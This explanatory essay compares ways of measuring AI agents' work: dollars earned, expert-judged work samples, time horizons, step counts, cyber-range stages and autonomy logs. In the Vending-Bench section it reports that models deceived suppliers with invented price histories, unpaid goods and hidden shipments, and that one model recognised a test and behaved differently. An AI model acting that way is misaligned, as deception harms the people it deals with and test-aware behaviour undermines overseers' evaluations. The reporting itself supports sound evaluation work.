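Both agents have an automation rate of 20%, but B earns more than 12 times as much. An employer who wants to know how often an agent's work will need redoing would use the automation rate, while an economist estimating how much spending could shift to AI would use the money earned.

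The same thing happened on a small scale in the first RLI results. Gemini 2.5 Pro and one version of the GPT-5 agent each completed 0.8% of the projects, or two out of 240. Gemini's two were worth $210 and GPT-5's were worth $858. Ranking the agents by money instead of projects completed also changed their order. Grok 4 completed five projects and also earned $858, while another version of the GPT-5 agent earned $1,180 from four.

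Totals in dollars are also noisier. In the invented benchmark, suppose an agent has a 20% chance of completing any job, whatever its price. The standard error of its share of jobs is 4 percentage points, but the standard error of its share of the money is 9.8 points. For measuring the share of the money, the 100 jobs are only as informative as about 17 equally priced ones. (The formula is the square of the total price divided by the sum of the squared prices.)

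Some RLI projects cost over $10,000. Completing one of them would have earned an agent more than the $6,626 that all seven setups in the first results earned together. A single project can't sway the automation rate this much, but the rate counts a $10,000 project the same as a $100 one.

### Running a business

A freelance project comes with a client and a price, while an agent that runs a business has to find customers or suppliers, set prices and avoid running out of cash. An early mistake can hurt the business months later. *Vending-Bench* (2025) used a simulated vending machine to test whether agents stay coherent over long periods. Each step was simple, but agents often did worse as the run went on.

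The current version is Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*. An agent starts with $500 and has one simulated year. It searches for wholesalers, negotiates by email, moves stock into the machine and pays a daily fee of $2. The run ends early if the agent misses the fee for more than ten days in a row. Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or go out of business, and customers can demand refunds. The score is the bank balance at the end, so unsold stock doesn't count.

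These are average balances from September 2026, including three models that Andon Labs added in *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026):

| Model | Developer | Final balance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | $11,182 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | $10,937 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | $10,537 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | $9,619 |
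| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | $9,235 |

Claude Opus 5.5 made less money on Vending-Bench 2 than two older Opus models, although it shared first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index in October. Claude Fable 5.2, which then set the record on that index, came only 12th on Vending-Bench 2. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) relays Andon Labs' explanation that Fable 5.2 realised it was in a test and recalled details from the benchmark's paper. It suspected a trap when a supplier went bankrupt, placed orders too small for wholesale prices, and bargained weakly. Its low balance may therefore partly reflect how it behaves when it thinks it is in a test.

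The balance alone would not have revealed any of this. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer benchmark of vending businesses, argues more generally that final outcomes give little information about why agents succeed or fail, and it also scores separate parts of the operation.

A balance also includes money that an agent made dishonestly. Andon Labs found that all three of September's new models deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods that it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 hid duplicate shipments. A real business that did this might lose its suppliers or end up in court.

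In December 2026, Andon Labs moved its testing to the real economy with *Make Me a Million-Bench*. Three models each invented and ran five businesses, and all 15 lost money. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each business got $1,000, a bank account and a way to take payments, and that the agents had no human help.

| Model | Sales across five businesses | Average loss per business |
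|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

Astra came first because it spent the least. Every model in the test lost money, so an agent that did nothing would have beaten them all. Few human founders would make a profit in 77 hours either, so the result is poor evidence about whether agents can run a business. But it does show that profit is a bad way to rank agents until at least some of them make money.

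### What a price measures

Prices depend on the difficulty of the work, but also on how many people can do it, where they live and how well they negotiate. RLI professionals earned about $21 an hour, while METR paid its software contractors $50–100. Brand and Burnham point out that two hours of an experienced corporate lawyer's time could cost more than the average 29-hour RLI project, but the higher price does not make the legal task harder for an AI.

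Competition also affects how much an agent earns. Andon Labs runs an arena in which several agents operate machines at the same location. GPT-6 Sol's average balance there was $10,530, 27% less than when it operated alone.

Even within a single market, price is probably a poor guide to how difficult a job is for an agent. Larger jobs usually pay more, and Brand and Burnham found that pay on RLI projects correlates well with the hours people reported. But the Center for AI Safety found that agents' success on the RLI does not fall as human hours rise. Some digital art and coding takes a person hours and an agent minutes, while agents still fail at jobs that a skilled professional does quickly, such as transcribing music. OpenAI also found that price did not predict success on SWE-Lancer.

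Advocates of money metrics can accept all this, because a client who saves $3,000 benefits equally whether the job was hard or easy. Prices are a useful measure of value, but they can't replace human time as a measure of difficulty. On the RLI, human time doesn't work as a measure of difficulty either.

Even as a measure of value, the RLI covers only part of the market. Its projects come from 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. It excludes work that involves talking to the client or working in a team, and it over-represents multimedia work because evaluators have to view the results on a web platform. Fable 5.2's 41.3% therefore doesn't measure the share of remote work that AI can do, let alone the share of jobs it will replace. Brand and Burnham expect that even AI agents with very high scores would mostly shift professionals from doing the work to delegating and checking it.

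Total payouts and automation rates also have a maximum, since no agent can earn more than $143,991 on the RLI or complete more than 100% of the projects. The best automation rate doubled about every three months between October 2025 and November 2026, but at 41.3% it can double only once more. That doubling would also require more improvement than the early ones did. Going from 41.3% to 82.6% is a gain of 1.9 in log-odds, compared with 0.7 for going from 2.5% to 5%. Profit has no formal maximum, although one vending machine can serve only a limited number of customers.

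The hardest problem is that AI can change the prices. Suppose an agent completes ten projects that used to cost $600 each. At the old prices, it earns $6,000. If every client can now get the same work from an agent for $50, the ten projects bring in $500, so a better agent could earn less than a worse one did before prices fell.

The RLI keeps its old prices, which makes results comparable over time but means that "dollars earned" gradually stops describing what anyone would pay. Mazeika and colleagues therefore propose a second measure, which they call autoflation. It tracks the cost of buying the whole set of projects when the client chooses the cheapest acceptable option for each, much as a consumer price index tracks a fixed basket of goods:

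autoflation = 1 − (cost with the cheapest acceptable option for each project) / (cost with humans only)

Suppose three projects cost $100, $200 and $700 when people do them, and agents can do the first two for $10 and $20. The total cost falls from $1,000 to $730, so autoflation is 27%, even though agents can do two-thirds of the projects.

The formula leaves out the cost of failed attempts. Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 per project and succeeded on 15.8% of them. If it had spent the full budget every time, each accepted project would have cost about $950, well above the average human price of $600. The true cost was lower because most projects finished within budget. A client who knew which projects suited the agent could also avoid many of the failures, but a client who had to try the agent on everything might save much less than autoflation suggests.

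## The case for professional work samples

An employer who asks for a budget or a legal memo needs a document that is correct, follows the instructions, uses the right format and shows good judgment about what to include. Work samples test all of this at once because experts, or an AI model in their place, judge the finished product. The Remote Labor Index covers freelance projects, and GDPval and APEX-Agents cover office professions.

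Many failures show up only in the finished file. When OpenAI first ran GPT-5 on GDPval, over half of the PDFs it generated contained stray black squares, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had glaring formatting errors. A test that checked only the final numbers would have missed both. Telling GPT-5 to look at its pages before submitting them got rid of the squares, cut the share of PowerPoint files with glaring errors to 64%, and raised its win rate by five percentage points.

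### How GDPval works

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) draws its tasks from occupations in the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, it covers the occupations that earn the most in total among those that consist mainly of computer work. GPT-4o classified each duty as digital or not, and an occupation qualified if digital duties made up at least 60% of its work. The resulting 44 occupations include software developers, film editors and social workers, and together earn $3 trillion a year.

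Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, based on their own work. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the expert's deliverable. At least three reviewers checked every task. OpenAI has published 220 of the 1,320 tasks, five per occupation, and uses those 220 for the headline scores. The median published task takes an expert five hours.

Another expert in the same occupation sees the request and ranks the unlabelled deliverables from the models and the human expert. Each comparison takes over an hour. In the original study, each model attempted every task three times, and three experts graded each attempt. The headline score is the share of comparisons in which graders rate the model's work as better than the human expert's or equally good. Graders could sometimes guess which work came from a model because Grok occasionally referred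 to itself by name.

In the first results, from 2025, the best model was Claude Opus 4.1, which won or tied 47.6% of the time. These are the rates from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), published in April:

| Model | Wins or ties against the expert |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 82.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 82.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% |

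OpenAI's launch tables for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra do not include a win-or-tie rate. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) instead reports ratings from GDPval-AA, which compares models with one another.

Work that loses a comparison can still be useful. Patwardhan and colleagues gave a sample of GPT-5's losing deliverables to other experts, who most often called them acceptable but weaker than the human version. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were catastrophic. In another 23%, the new experts preferred GPT-5's work to the human version.

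Nor does a high win rate translate directly into time saved, because somebody has to check the work. If an expert reviews the model's deliverable and redoes the task whenever it falls short, the speed-up is:

speed-up = H / (M + R + (1 − w) · H)

Here H is the expert's time to do the task, M the model's time, R the review time and w the model's win rate. On average, H was 404 minutes and R was 109 minutes. GPT-5 worked 90 times as fast as the experts, but with a win rate of 39% the speed-up was only 1.12 times. Even a model that always won would give a speed-up of only about 3.6 times unless reviewing became faster.

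### APEX-Agents and rubrics

With a rubric, graders can score an agent's work without a human deliverable to compare it against. Mercor, which runs a marketplace for expert workers, uses rubrics in APEX-Agents, with an AI model as the judge.

*APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) describes how teams of bankers, consultants and lawyers acted out 33 client projects over five to ten days each. They played roles such as partner and analyst, sent one another emails and produced reports and spreadsheets. The result was 33 simulated workplaces with an average of 166 files each. Experts then wrote 480 tasks that an agent can do only by using those files. In one, the agent must calculate a company's price-to-earnings ratio by finding the share price in a valuation model and the earnings in the annual accounts.

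Each task has one to ten criteria, about four on average. The criteria cover only essentials, so an agent passes a task only if it meets all of them. In January 2026 the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, passed 24.0% of tasks and met an average of 39.5% of the criteria per task.

Mercor released version 1.1 in September, after auditing the tasks and replacing the AI judge. The new judge gives no credit for "scattergunning", where a model offers several answers instead of committing to one. Mercor (2026) points out that a banker normally picks one set of assumptions instead of submitting a separate valuation for each possible set.

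The leaderboard now ranks models by the average share of criteria they meet, according to Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents*, so its scores are not comparable with the 24.0% from January. The top score below comes from Mercor's newsletter page, and the others come from its *APEX Benchmarks*.

| Model | Average share of criteria met |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 82.4% (±4.3) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 75.5% (±4.7) |
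| Claude Opus 5.5 | 73.5% (±4.9) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68.6% (±4.9) |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 67.8% (±5.1) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 65.8% (±5.1) |

Gemini 4 Argon probably completes far fewer than 82% of the tasks. If every task had four criteria and the model met each one independently, it would pass only 46% of the tasks. The true rate is likely to be higher, because failures tend to cluster in the same tasks. In January, the same calculation would have predicted a pass rate of 2% for Gemini 3 Flash, whose actual rate was 24%.

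*BankerToolBench* (2026), which introduces a competing benchmark for investment banking, objects that APEX-Agents' banking tasks are small. They take a person 1.36 hours on average, have fewer than three criteria each, and only 17% require a file. Most of APEX-Agents therefore tests whether an agent can find and calculate the right answer, and provides little evidence of whether it can produce a polished document. Mercor also licenses datasets built by the same network of experts. An agent trained on them might do better on APEX-Agents than on equally difficult work from elsewhere.

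### Winning a comparison and failing a rubric

A piece of work can be better than an expert's and still fail a strict rubric. Suppose a client wants a report with ten essential elements. A model correctly includes each element independently 90% of the time, a human expert does so 85% of the time, and graders prefer the report with more correct elements.

| | Model | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the rubric (all ten elements) | 35% | 20% |
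| Model wins or ties the comparison | 76% | |

In most of the comparisons that the model wins or ties, its report is still missing something. An employer choosing between a person and a model for a job would want the comparison, because the person makes mistakes too. But the rubric is the better guide if a missing element would make the report unusable.

Work can also satisfy every item on a checklist and still fall short of professional standards, as some Remote Labor Index designs did. An expert comparing two documents can notice a misleading chart or a missing warning that the checklist left out.

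The grading method can affect which model looks better. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra met every criterion on 31% of attempts at GDP.pdf, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But on GDPval-AA, Astra's rating was about 45 points lower than Sol's, which means judges would prefer Sol's work about 56% of the time. The two benchmarks also have different tasks, so the grading method may explain only part of the reversal.

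### Missing context and disagreeing graders

GDPval's requests specify what the client wants and where to find the information. In real jobs, working this out can be much of the task. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* notes that models seemed to do worse in occupations that depend on relationships built over time or on understanding what a client wants without being told.

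Patwardhan and colleagues tested part of this objection by cutting the requests to 42% of their original length, removing details such as where to find data in the files and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. The reported win rates therefore probably overstate how well models handle vague requests.

Benchmark builders can respond by making agents find the context. APEX-Agents does this to some extent by hiding the relevant facts among many files. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) goes further, with 50 simulated tax cases in which records conflict and clients don't know what to ask. In one, a client who moved out of her flat in August 2024 asks whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. An agent correctly told her that either date would qualify for a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains. But it did not warn her that she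 would lose the tax break if the sale slipped past August 2027, which a tax adviser should mention even though she didn't ask.

Another objection is that experts often disagree about which work is better. On GDPval, two human graders agreed 71% of the time, on a scale that gives half credit when one of them calls a tie. Two people choosing winners by coin toss would agree 50% of the time. Ignoring ties, we would expect 71% agreement if each grader independently identified the better deliverable about 82% of the time. A model whose work was always better would then win only about 82% of its comparisons. This ceiling rises when the difference in quality is obvious, because graders then agree more often. Still, disagreement between graders makes high win rates hard to interpret.

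AI graders are cheaper but have their own biases. OpenAI's automated grader, based on GPT-5, agreed with human experts 66% of the time. It agreed less often when judging work from strong OpenAI models, which fits the self-preference that Arena found in AI judges. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend grading by human experts.

Rubrics make grading easier for an AI judge, because checking for a specific number requires less judgment than choosing the better of two reports. The original APEX-Agents judge matched expert labels on 98.5% of 747 criteria. The judge was a version of Gemini 3 Flash, which also topped the leaderboard, so it might have favored its own model's work. But it wrongly passed only one of the 84 criteria that Vidgen and colleagues checked for Gemini 3 Flash's work. That is reassuring, though 84 criteria are too few to rule out a small bias.

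The judge wrongly failed 1.9% of the criteria that agents had met. These errors add up when an answer must meet every criterion to pass. If the errors are independent, a perfect answer to a task with four criteria has about a 7% chance of failing.

### When models usually beat the expert

GDPval's win-or-tie rate cannot exceed 100%, and the leading models already score close enough to that limit to be hard to separate. In April, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 scored higher than their more expensive Pro versions, by 2.6 points and one point respectively. With one verdict on each of 220 tasks, a score of 85% has a standard error of 2.4 points, so these gaps could easily be due to chance.

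Patwardhan and colleagues argue that GDPval has no upper limit because OpenAI could replace the human deliverables with work from increasingly strong models. This would make it possible to distinguish between models again, but the score would become a pairwise rating of models and no longer show how a model compares with a professional.

Harder tasks would preserve the human standard. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) introduced a benchmark in November on which the best model scored 12%. It covers fields such as chip design, biology and law, and deliberately leaves out government, property and insurance. They think choosing occupations by their share of GDP, as GDPval does, is a mistake because they expect most AI revenue to come from a few fields where advanced models are worth their cost. Their selection is better for tracking the strongest models, while GDPval's is better for estimating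 how much of the economy's office work AI could do, provided the tasks are hard enough.

### Fitting a time horizon to work samples

Work-sample benchmarks often record how long each task takes a person, so an analyst could fit a time horizon to them. GDPval looks promising because its tasks range from 15 minutes to 605 hours, and in 2025 models' win rates fell steadily as tasks got longer. But a 50% horizon on GDPval would be the task length at which a model matches or beats an expert half the time, not the length at which it succeeds half the time.

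The recorded times are also rough. In GDPval, experts reported their own times, and other professionals checked them. For APEX-Agents, Vidgen and colleagues had new experts do 96 of the tasks. These took 1.37 hours on average, but the estimates averaged 1.70 hours, which is 24% too long. That error is small compared with those in METR's data, but most APEX-Agents tasks are probably too similar in length to support a good time-horizon fit.

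Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, fitted the same kind of curve as METR to a broad set of work samples. They took 6,648 tasks from the US Labor Department's list of occupational duties and created specific examples of each. Forty-one language models released up to 2025 answered in text. Workers with relevant experience estimated how long each example would take a person and rated the answers from 1 to 9. A score of 7 or more meant a manager would accept the answer without edits.

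Across all models, their fitted curve was:

log-odds of acceptance = 1.02 − 0.27 · log₁₀(human time in minutes)

The fitted curve predicts acceptance 63% of the time for one-hour tasks and 57% for ten-hour tasks. When Mertens and colleagues refitted METR's data, they found a slope four times as steep. With that slope, a 63% success rate at one hour would fall to 37% at ten hours.

They call automation a crashing wave if the curve is steep, meaning that models quickly go from failing at tasks of a certain length to succeeding at them. They call it a rising tide if the curve is shallow, meaning that success improves on short and long tasks together. Their results fit the rising tide. In about half of the occupational groups, they found no statistically significant relationship between task length and success.

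A time horizon makes little sense on such a flat curve. The formula gives a 50% horizon of about 100 hours and an 80% horizon of about three seconds. Nguyen and Fithian define the horizon only when success rates fall as human time rises, and for many occupations these data do not establish that they do. In METR's units, the slope is about 0.08, far below the cut-off of 0.25 that METR used when it compared domains.

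The flat curve also exaggerates the speed of progress. Between spring 2024 and summer 2025, the success rate of leading models on 90-minute tasks rose from about 60% to just over 70%, which means the time horizon doubled every 2.7 months. With the steeper slope from METR's data, the same improvement would mean a doubling about every 11 months. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates.

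The two measures can give opposite answers about where progress is faster. The doubling time was 1.6 months for answers that were better than an average worker's and 2.7 months for minimally acceptable ones, which looks like faster progress at the higher standard. But halving the failure rate would take 3.2 to 4.5 years at the higher standard and 2.2 to 2.8 years at the lower one.

Errors in the human times could explain the flat curve only if the typical estimate were wrong by a factor of 5.5, which Mertens and colleagues consider implausible. They think the kind of task is a more likely explanation, since METR's tasks mostly have definite right answers and their own often do not.

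Their design may also flatten the curve. The models had no tools or files, and the instructions limited every answer to 700 words. Few week-long projects end in a 700-word document, so for the longest jobs, workers may have been judging a sketch instead of the full work. GDPval required complete deliverables, and models did worse on its longer tasks. The flat curve is therefore good evidence about short written answers but weaker evidence about agents that must produce finished work.

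## The case for counting steps and actions

If human time predicts success as poorly as Mertens and colleagues found, an analyst can count the agent's steps instead. A step might be a command, a calculation or one stage of a larger job. The agent's log records what it did, so nobody has to pay people to do the tasks.

Step counts also come closer to what METR set out to measure, which is how well agents string actions together. The time a person takes to do a task also depends on how fast they read and type. When all the steps are simple and alike, the result depends mainly on how many steps the agent can complete without a mistake.

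### How small improvements add up

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, the steps are independent, and a single mistake ruins the task. The chance of getting two steps right is p × p, and the chance of getting n steps right is:

success rate = p^n

The 50% length is the value of n at which p^n = 0.5. Taking logarithms of both sides gives n · ln p = ln 0.5, so:

n = ln 0.5 / ln p

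For an 80% success rate, 0.8 replaces 0.5.

| Accuracy per step | Length at 50% success | Length at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 steps | 2 steps |
| 99% | 69 steps | 22 steps |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 223 steps |
| 99.99% | 6,931 steps | 2,231 steps |

When per-step accuracy is high, the 50% length is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this to explain how progress can look slow on short tasks and fast on long ones. A rise in accuracy from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one point on a test of single steps, but it multiplies the 50% length by ten. Task length can therefore keep doubling while each gain in accuracy is smaller than the last.

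The same arithmetic shows why success on long tasks is hard to predict from short tests. If an agent makes one error in 1,000 test steps, its estimated 50% length is 693 steps, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 120 to 27,000 steps.

### Testing execution without planning

An agent can fail a long task because it chose a bad plan, lacked some knowledge or made a slip while carrying out a good plan. Sinha and colleagues isolated slips by supplying the plan and the knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

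The models came from the open-weight Qwen3 and Gemma3 families and had to answer without reasoning first. All but the smallest two got the first step right almost every time, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs by turn 15. Larger models went more turns before making an error, although the task required no knowledge that the smaller ones might lack.

Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversation went on, which contradicts the assumption of a constant p. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy had dropped somewhat even when all the earlier answers were correct, so the length of the conversation lowers accuracy by itself. Accuracy dropped further as the share of errors rose, an effect they call self-conditioning.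 They suggest that it arises because language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, which makes another wrong answer more likely after a series of wrong answers.

Length did almost no harm to models with over 200 billion parameters, but they still self-conditioned. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not self-condition, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

Reasoning also let models do many more steps in a single turn. Sinha and colleagues gave several leading models of 2025 increasingly long lists of words to add up at once, to find the longest list each could add up correctly 80% of the time. The last column shows the constant accuracy per step that would produce the same result.

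| Model | Steps at 80% success | Implied accuracy per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.990% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 99.948% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.942% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.814% |

Less than 0.2 percentage points of accuracy separates GPT-5 from Gemini 2.5 Pro, but GPT-5's list was 18 times as long.

These counts don't show how many steps the models could do in a real project. A model can add up a list in separate groups, so the steps don't have to follow one another. An agent that can run code could also solve the whole task with a short program. Sinha and colleagues reply that much real work is too fuzzy to turn into a program, and that repeatedly choosing the right tools also requires reliable execution. They describe success on their task as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks.

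Later work has found that longer tasks can still make reasoning models less accurate. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gave Qwen3-8B chains of arithmetic in which each step multiplies the previous result by one listed number and adds another. Some chains had 24 steps, and others had the same 24 followed by 24 more. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, but in only 573 when it continued.

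Longer lists of numbers in the prompt accounted for most of the drop. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, did 31.5 percentage points worse on its first 48 steps when the chain had 96 steps, and the longer lists accounted for about half of that effect.

The basic formula, which assumes constant accuracy per step, would have badly overestimated Qwen3-8B's success rate on 48 steps. The model succeeded 87% of the time on 24 steps, so the formula predicts 76% on 48. Zhao's figures imply that the actual rate was at most 22%.

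### Mistakes that agents correct

The formula also assumes that agents never recover from a mistake, and Sinha and colleagues' score gives no credit for correcting one. But real agents can often correct their mistakes. For example, a coding agent might introduce a bug, see a test fail and fix it.

Suppose an agent gets 99% of its steps right and corrects nine in ten of its mistakes before they do any damage. Only one step in 1,000 causes a failure, so the 50% length is 693 steps. An analyst who counted every mistake as a failure would put it at 69, a tenth of the correct figure. The formula still works if p means the chance that a step causes no lasting error, but to measure p, someone has to decide which errors lasted.

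### Ord's half-life model

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, applied the same idea to human time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. Its success rate then declines like the number of atoms in a radioactive sample:

success rate = 2^(−t/h)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, and h is the agent's half-life, which is also its 50% time horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

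One number is therefore enough to predict an agent's success rate at every task length. The 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about one-seventieth of it. METR's curve needs two fitted numbers for each agent, but Ord found that the one-number curve fitted METR's original data about as well.

One explanation for a constant failure rate is that long tasks consist of many subtasks and the agent has to succeed at all of them. Ord took the model's good fit as indirect evidence for this, and as a sign that the agents of early 2025 were not very good at recovering from mistakes. The people in METR's data did better on long tasks than a constant failure rate predicts. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which would imply 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate was over 20%. They may have been better at fixing errors, but averaging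 people of different ability would produce a similar curve.

Ord has since changed position, concluding after an analysis by Gus Hamilton that agents' failure rates probably decline during a task. Hamilton fitted a curve with a second parameter, k, which equals 1 if the failure rate is constant and less than 1 if it falls as a task goes on. Zhao reports that Hamilton found k values of 0.6 to 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for people. If failure rates do decline, the half-life model is too pessimistic about tasks longer than the 50% horizon and too optimistic about shorter ones.

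Zhao argues that these curves cannot show what happens within a task. Suppose an agent has a one-hour half-life on half of the tasks and an eight-hour half-life on the rest. Its failure rate is constant on each task. But averaged over all the tasks, 29% of attempts seem to fail in the first hour and only 9% of the remaining attempts in the ninth. The rate appears to fall because hardly any attempts at the harder tasks last that long.

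Repeated runs help separate the two explanations, because an agent that always passes some tasks and always fails others must find some tasks harder than others. An anonymous 2026 paper that Zhao discusses used METR's repeated runs to correct for these differences in difficulty and found values of k above 1, meaning that failures became more likely as tasks went on. The correction assumes that the first hour of a long task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao's arithmetic experiments contradict the equivalent assumption for steps, but nobody has tested the assumption on METR's tasks.

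Step records could settle whether agents do worse in the later half of a run, because they show directly whether the run was still correct halfway through. METR's curves use only the final result of each run. This is a good reason to record steps even when the headline number is based on human time.

### Stages completed in simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measures progress on long cyberattacks by counting steps. It builds cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model tries to take over. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

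In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026), Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps of a cyber range, and Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, in three of its ten attempts. If only full completions counted, Opus 4.6 would have scored zero, the same as a model that could barely start.

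The drawback is that steps differ in size. Completing 16 of 32 steps may not mean doing half the work, and a designer could change the score by splitting one step into three. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* defends human timings as a more objective measure of difficulty than the alternatives, even though AISI has timed people on only a little over a third of the tasks in its separate suite of short exercises.

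Unequal steps also make it difficult to predict how an agent would do on a longer task. Suppose one agent has a 99.9% chance of completing each of 31 easy steps and a 50% chance on one hard step, while a second agent has a 97.8% chance on each of the 32 steps. Both finish just under half the time. With 32 more easy steps, the first agent would finish 47% of the time and the second 24%, if the second agent's accuracy stayed the same.

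AISI found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that step counts alone don't show why a model stalls. It may lack the skill for one particular step, or it may not be able to sustain a long operation.

The count also depends on how many tokens a model may use (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per run and expected Mythos Preview to get further with a higher limit. It therefore plots the average number of steps against the tokens used, which shows how much of a model's progress comes from using more tokens.

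By December 2026, partial progress could no longer separate the best models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder range with stronger security and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved this range in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and the network contained a configuration error.

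GPT-6.2 Astra was still faster and cheaper than GPT-6 Astra. Its median solution took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429. The stages are also harder to define without a planted route, because two models might get in by different paths.

### Fewer actions than a person

A better agent completes more steps on a fixed list, but often needs fewer steps when only the goal is fixed. A programmer who finds a bug at once runs fewer commands than one who searches every file, so ranking agents by the number of actions they take could put the worse one first.

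ARC-AGI-3 solves this problem by comparing agents with people. It is a set of simple games with no instructions, so a player has to work out both the rules and the goal. According to ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the benchmark, the score depends on how many levels an agent completes and how many actions it takes compared with a human baseline. An action is a move that affects the game, so reasoning and tool calls don't count.

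The score uses the square of an agent's efficiency relative to the baseline, so an agent that takes twice as many actions gets a quarter of the credit for a level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Blind trial and error therefore scores very little. At the launch in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%, according to The Decoder.

Scores based on action counts depend on the choice of human baseline. ARC Prize originally used the second-best person on each level. Its paper *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a level where an unlucky early choice could put the minimum number of actions out of reach, however well someone played afterwards. ARC Prize now uses the median among people who completed the level. This reduces the effect of luck but also makes the test easier, so scores from before and after the change are not directly comparable.

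GPT-6 Astra has now passed that baseline. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person, though ARC Prize had expected people to stay more efficient even after models learned to finish the games.

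The result depends heavily on the scaffold. Astra's best score was 62.7% with the standard scaffold, which carries forward only the notes the model saves. It reached 99.9% with a scaffold that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests. At the low effort setting, the scores were 17.5% and 98.0%, respectively.

Action counts also leave out the thinking between moves. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000, whereas ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game attempted. Using few actions is valuable where each action is slow, expensive or risky, as in a laboratory experiment, but matters much less where an agent can easily try things on a copy of the environment.

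### Working without interruption

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses records from Claude Code to measure how long agents work before they stop. It defines a turn as the time from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then declined somewhat.

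These data come from people's real work instead of a test, but neither the task nor the number of steps is fixed. Turns get shorter when a model is faster or divides a job among several agents, but users give better models harder jobs, which makes turns longer. Anthropic could observe only the combined effect. Turn length did not jump when new models came out, so changes in how people used Claude Code probably contributed to the increase.

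At the time, METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at nearly five hours. Anthropic concludes that users give agents less independence than the models could handle. The comparison is weak evidence for this, because METR's figure measures how long tasks take humans, while Anthropic's measures how long the agent runs.

Anthropic's figures for its own staff are easier to interpret because they include success rates. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. However, Claude itself judged which sessions had succeeded.

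Users do not always want a long turn without interruptions. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, and a good question can prevent hours of wasted work. Experienced users let Claude act without step-by-step approval in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users. But they also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns versus 5% for new users, because they watched the work and stepped in when something went wrong.

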